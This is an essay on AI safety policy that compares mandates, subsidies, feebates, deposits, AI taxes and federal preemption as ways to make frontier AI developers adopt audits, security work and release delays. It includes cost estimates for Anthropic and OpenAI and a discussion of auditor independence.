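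Losing a payment works like a fine here. If a developer would forfeit a $100 million subsidy by admitting that a safeguard had failed, it has the same reason to stay silent, so it should probably keep the subsidy if it reports and fixes the fault quickly. Developers then lose less by being careless, which is why the exception for serious cases matters. A safe harbor also doesn't reduce the cost of a delay, so a developer may prefer silence even with full immunity from fines.

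### Who pays the auditor

Philanthropists and the developers themselves currently fund most assessments of frontier AI. When a developer pays the auditor and a large reward depends on the verdict, the auditor is under pressure to approve. An auditor that charges $1 million and refuses a certificate worth $100 million may be replaced the next year by a more lenient one. If California had enacted the original SB 813, the private certifiers whose approval gave developers immunity could have faced the same problem.

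Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on the findings, but they don't think this is enough, because the auditor may still worry about losing future work and access. In other fields, regulators often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that specialised in frontier AI and had five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each.

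Failures at Enron and Boeing show the danger of relying on checkers who depend on the company they check. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron, and it was partly checking work it had helped design. Boeing employees certified parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure from management. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

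The best evidence that a different arrangement can work comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered. Emissions are also much easier to recheck than the safety of an AI model.

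Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of money for audits, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but don't choose between them. The choice seems fairly easy when the reward is money, because the government could withhold 2% of each $100 million payment and use the $2 million to hire an auditor. The government would choose the auditor and pay it the same fee whatever it found. Liability relief involves no payment to deduct from, so developers that apply for it would have to pay into a pool.

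A government that pays AI developers for safety isn't neutral either, because officials who have announced a scheme will want developers to qualify. OSHA was slow to remove unsafe workplaces from its programme while it was trying to expand it. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues would put a separate non-profit body in charge of the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed. Its board would include members from outside the AI and auditing industries. The body could have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, and could withdraw the credentials of auditors who had passed developers they should have failed.

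## Combining payments with mandates

Good audits can show whether a developer took a safety measure, but a government must still decide whether to require the measure, pay for it, or both. The choice depends heavily on cost. A government can use developers' accounts for 2026 to estimate the cost of the most expensive measure, a delayed release.

### The price of a month's delay

Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It had risen by $10 billion in a month, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), so monthly sales grew by about $833 million during October.

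Suppose a one-month delay to a new model stops all of that growth, and the company then takes six months to catch up. Its monthly sales fall behind by up to $833 million, and it loses about $2.9 billion in sales in total. If its existing models still produce half of the growth during the delay, it loses about $1.5 billion.

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and forecasts about $105 billion for 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). To reach that total, its monthly sales would have to grow by roughly $500 million each month. The same method then gives a loss of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion.

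Most of the revenue lost on these sales would be lost profit. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At most 27% of its compute spending, or about 15 cents per dollar of sales, went on serving paying customers. Losing a sale might not save even that amount, because some of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for computing capacity it doesn't use.

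The time a developer needs to catch up is a guess. Anthropic would lose about $1.2 billion if it caught up in two months, but more than $10 billion if it stayed a month behind for a year. These estimates are still precise enough to compare a delay with other measures.

| Measure | Rough cost to one large developer |
|---|---|
| Outside audit at AAL-2 | $1 million or more |
| Security overhaul | $40 million–$140 million |
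| Six months of monitoring, if a tenth of Anthropic's compute needed it | $180 million |
| One-month delay | $0.9 billion–$2.9 billion |

The audit figure comes from Brundage and colleagues. The security figures are the invented figures from the three-developer example, because developers don't publish real ones. The monitoring figure is OpenAI's 20% overhead applied to Anthropic's spending.

### What public money could buy

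The government could easily afford audits. If deep, year-round auditing cost $5 million a year per developer, covering five developers would cost $25 million a year. The government could also afford to train auditors, share the cost of security work and fund safety research. Monitoring would be affordable at first, but its cost would grow with the developers' use of compute.

Paying five developers $2 billion each for a one-month delay would cost $10 billion, nearly half of the total HITECH paid to hospitals.

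A developer might also refuse the money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's filing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow down only if the whole industry did. If so, a mandate for its rivals to slow down would do more than a payment to persuade Anthropic to do the same.

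OpenAI probably needs money more. It expects to spend $45 billion more cash in 2026 than it takes in, and it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. But $2 billion would cover just over two weeks of that shortfall, and OpenAI could spend it on catching up afterwards.

A mandate that applies to every developer makes delay cheaper for each one. If two-thirds of Anthropic's $2.9 billion loss from a delay came from customers switching to rivals, making the rivals wait too would cut the loss to about $1 billion. So a government that wants a delay should order it for everyone first and only then consider compensation.

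### Four designs

A government can use a mandate alone, a payment alone, or a mandate with compensation for some of the cost. It can also use a feebate, which charges developers that fall short of a standard and pays the proceeds to those that meet it.

| Design | Likely adherence | Public cost | Smaller developers | When funding ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate alone | High if the expected penalty exceeds the cost of complying | Enforcement | Fixed costs are hardest on them, unless the law exempts them | The duty remains |
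| Payment alone | Only developers whose costs the payment covers | Payments to all that comply, including those that would have anyway | Cash is most useful to them | Developers keep new equipment but may stop ongoing work |
| Mandate with compensation | At least as high as with the mandate alone | Enforcement, plus payments to all that qualify | The government can cover their fixed costs | The duty remains and developers pay for it themselves |
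| Feebate | Higher than with the fee alone, but the rebate can't win over the last developer | Mostly administration | A flat fee is hard on them, but a share of revenue is not | It needs no budget, but rebates shrink as more developers comply |

A mandate alone seems best for cheap measures that inspectors can easily check. A $1 million audit would cost Anthropic about 0.0015% of its annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. The same audit would cost a developer at California's $500 million revenue threshold 0.2%. That is affordable, but a much smaller company might struggle.

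Compensating developers for the cost of a mandate can be useful even though the law already requires compliance, because it lets legislators set a more demanding standard without driving out small companies. For example, the government could reimburse 75% of the first $2 million of each developer's audit costs. This would cost at most $1.5 million per developer and matter most to the smallest ones.

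Payments can also come before penalties, as they did under HITECH, which gave hospitals time and money to prepare. The same order would suit audits, because there are too few auditors for a strict mandate to work immediately. It would work poorly for delays, since a developer can't prepare for a delay by buying equipment.

### A feebate for five developers

Suppose five developers would have to spend $20 million, $40 million, $55 million, $70 million and $150 million to meet a security standard. Each developer that fails pays a $60 million fee, and those that pass share the fees equally. A developer that passes avoids the fee and also receives a share of the fees collected.

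| Developers that pass | Fees collected | Rebate for each | Total gain from passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $240m | $240m | $300m |
| 2 | $180m | $90m | $150m |
| 3 | $120m | $40m | $100m |
| 4 | $60m | $15m | $75m |
| 5 | none | none | $60m |

With only the fee, the first three developers would meet the standard, which costs each of them less than $60 million. With the rebate, the fourth would too, because it would spend $70 million to gain $75 million. The fifth would still prefer to pay the fee. The government doesn't need a budget for the rebates, but it gives up the $120 million it would have collected from the fourth and fifth developers with only the fee.

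If F is the fee, n the number of developers and k the number that pass, the gain from passing is:

F × n/k

When every developer passes, n/k is 1 and the gain is just the fee. A rebate therefore can't persuade the last developer to comply, because there would be nobody left to pay for it. In the example, the fee itself would have to rise to $150 million to do that. This is a serious weakness of rebates in frontier AI, where a single reckless developer could cause a disaster.

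The feebate also fails if no developer can pass, perhaps because there aren't enough auditors. Each of the five would then pay $60 million, and the government would collect $300 million without making anyone safer. It could use that money to train auditors.

The rebate also gives developers a reason to want their rivals to fail. If one of the four that passed shared a technique that helped the fifth pass, all four would lose their $15 million rebates. Developers might keep useful safety methods secret, or lobby for a standard that only they can meet. The government could avoid this by promising a fixed rebate of $15 million, but if all five passed, it would owe $75 million and have no fees to pay it with.

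A deposit avoids the problem because each developer funds its own reward. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests that AI companies pay a deposit, which the government would return with interest after a set period if their model had caused no safety issues. A developer with a 10% chance of losing a $500 million deposit could justify spending up to $25 million to halve that chance. The government would also already hold the money if the company later went bankrupt. But the deposit would give the developer another reason to hide an accident and couldn't deter harms much larger than the deposit.

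### Using a tax on AI to fund rewards

Several proposals from 2026 would tax AI companies for other reasons, and some of these taxes could provide the fee for a feebate. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on AI revenue, tokens and windfall profits, among others, without recommending any one of them. None of the 34 is a charge for failing a safety standard, but a government could refund part of a general tax to developers that pass an audit.

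A tax on revenue would be simplest. At 0.5%, OpenAI would owe $175 million on its 2026 revenue of about $35 billion, and Anthropic would owe $340 million a year at its third-quarter pace. A developer with revenue of $500 million would owe $2.5 million. A full refund for developers that pass would give the two large companies a strong reason to complete even a $140 million security overhaul. The refund would barely motivate the small developer, so the standard for small developers would have to be much cheaper to meet.

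A tax on profits wouldn't work, because OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter and Anthropic had one of $567 million. Both companies would have to pay a tax on tokens. Such a tax would also discourage heavy use of AI, much like the output tax that Fullerton and Mohr recommended combining with subsidies.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would also recover tax benefits from unsafe developers and use the money to fund public safety work. Because the money wouldn't go to rival developers, this gives them no reason to want each other to fail. But it only works if unsafe developers have received tax benefits, and Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable.

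Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, according to Ramzanali. Congress could reward safety without new spending by making a small part of these breaks conditional on an audit, though the companies would see this as a tax increase.

### Who should pay?

Many people would object to paying AI developers even if it worked. One common view of fairness is that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it. Under that rule, the cost of safety falls on the developer's shareholders and customers, who also get most of the benefit from its models.

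AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists federal support that the industry already gets, including tax credits for data centres, help with foreign sales, and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres. Ramzanali argues that AI has almost certainly cost the public more than it has raised in tax. Taxpayers could reasonably ask why they should pay for an audit of a company with more than $100 billion at its disposal.

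The argument for sharing the cost is strongest for research. Trout distinguishes small improvements to existing safety methods from exploratory research into new ones. Exploratory research requires a large upfront investment, and competitors can use the results, so companies probably do too little of it. Governments fund basic science for the same reason.

A developer may also deserve compensation when the rules change after it has invested. Suppose it lawfully spends $1 billion training a model, and the government then bans the model's release under a new law. The developer is a little like a farmer whose flock officials have killed to contain bird flu. But its claim to compensation is weak if it expected the rule. OpenAI has asked Congress to require alignment tests before release, so it would have little basis for calling a loss unforeseeable if one of its models failed such a test.

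A fair way to divide the costs would be for each developer to pay for testing and securing its own models, and for public money to fund knowledge that everyone can use. That would rule out paying a rich company to delay a dangerous model. A government with no power to stop the release might still pay, but the payment would be more like a ransom than a fair share of the cost.

### Are payments easier to pass than mandates?

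In April 2026, Arbel argued that American politics favoured rewards. Tax credits "neither impose compliance costs nor slow development", and they don't require senators to argue for restricting American companies. Arbel also saw little organised support in Washington for mandates.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and fine them up to $1 million a day for violating its safety requirements.

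On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The proposed rules included independent assessment, incident reporting, monitoring for misaligned behaviour and alignment tests that a model must pass before release. Stanciuc cautioned that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

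Meanwhile, senators were drafting a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Their bill would also let the government block the release of some unsafe models and let companies challenge its decisions in court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

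The power to block a release would matter much more than the daily fine. A $1 million daily fine comes to $30 million a month, about 1% of the $2.9 billion that a month's delay might cost Anthropic. No developer would delay a valuable model just to avoid that fine, but a legal block would force it to.

The Senate talks then stalled, and by 29 September the negotiators had ruled out any committee action before the November election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Safety advocates considered this weaker than the FRONTIER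 Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July.

Arbel underestimated the interest in mandates but was right that they would be hard to pass in Congress. But payments haven't done better. Congress has not enacted the 25% tax credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation began promoting in March 2025, while California, New York and Illinois have enacted mandates. Payments may also be unpopular with voters. In a poll that Ramzanali cites, 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

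Arbel's other argument for rewards is stronger. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably safe, so a detailed mandate might require the wrong things. Rewards could help developers find better methods, which courts and regulators could later treat as the standard of reasonable care. Arbel's example is Volvo, which made three-point seat belts standard in 1959. The United States began requiring seat belts in new cars in 1968. But Volvo acted without a subsidy, so the example is better evidence that voluntary safety measures can lead to mandates than that payments can.

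Arbel doesn't rely on rewards alone, either. In another essay, he argues for taxation and a government right to pause AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Yonathan Arbel*.

### Preemption as a reward

Congress can also offer developers preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The June draft would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Anthropic's draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The Senate negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws.

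Preemption would probably benefit developers mainly by protecting them from stricter state laws in the future. Following one set of rules would also save them some legal work, but the frontier safety laws in California and New York are already similar and their fines are small. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state AI laws into a ceiling.

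Preemption costs the government almost nothing, but in these proposals it would apply to every developer, including one that breaks the new federal rules, so it isn't a conditional payment. Its value to the public therefore depends on what Congress gets in return. The exchange may be worthwhile if developers accept strong federal duties that Congress couldn't otherwise pass. If the federal duties are no stronger than the state ones, the public gives up future protection for very little, much as it would have under Illinois's SB 3444.

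Congress could instead override state rules only for developers that pass a demanding federal audit every year. A developer that failed would have to follow each state's rules again. Small developers would gain less from this, since they are already exempt from the heaviest state duties. The three-year limit in the June draft is also useful because Congress could let the override expire if developers behaved badly.

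OpenAI has pursued federal rules partly through the states. It backed four California bills, two of which Governor Newsom had signed by 9 September. It called this approach "reverse federalism", in which states create a common standard that Congress later adopts. The strategy depends on states being free to legislate first, and a broad federal override now would stop them from testing the next set of rules.

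### Developers abroad

A national government has little influence over a developer with no offices, customers or assets in the country. It can't collect a fine, and voters probably wouldn't accept paying a foreign competitor. Arbel's tax credit for buyers of certified AI could give foreign developers that want American customers a reason to get certified. It would have little effect on a model that anyone can download free, because there is no purchase to subsidise.

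Foreign competition also makes a domestic delay more expensive. The estimate that a common delay would cost Anthropic only about $1 billion assumed that all its rivals would wait. If half of the customers who would have switched to those rivals went to a foreign developer instead, the cost would rise to almost $2 billion. A longer delay could also let foreign developers catch up. A single country can therefore most safely require or pay for measures that barely slow its own developers, such as audits and better security.
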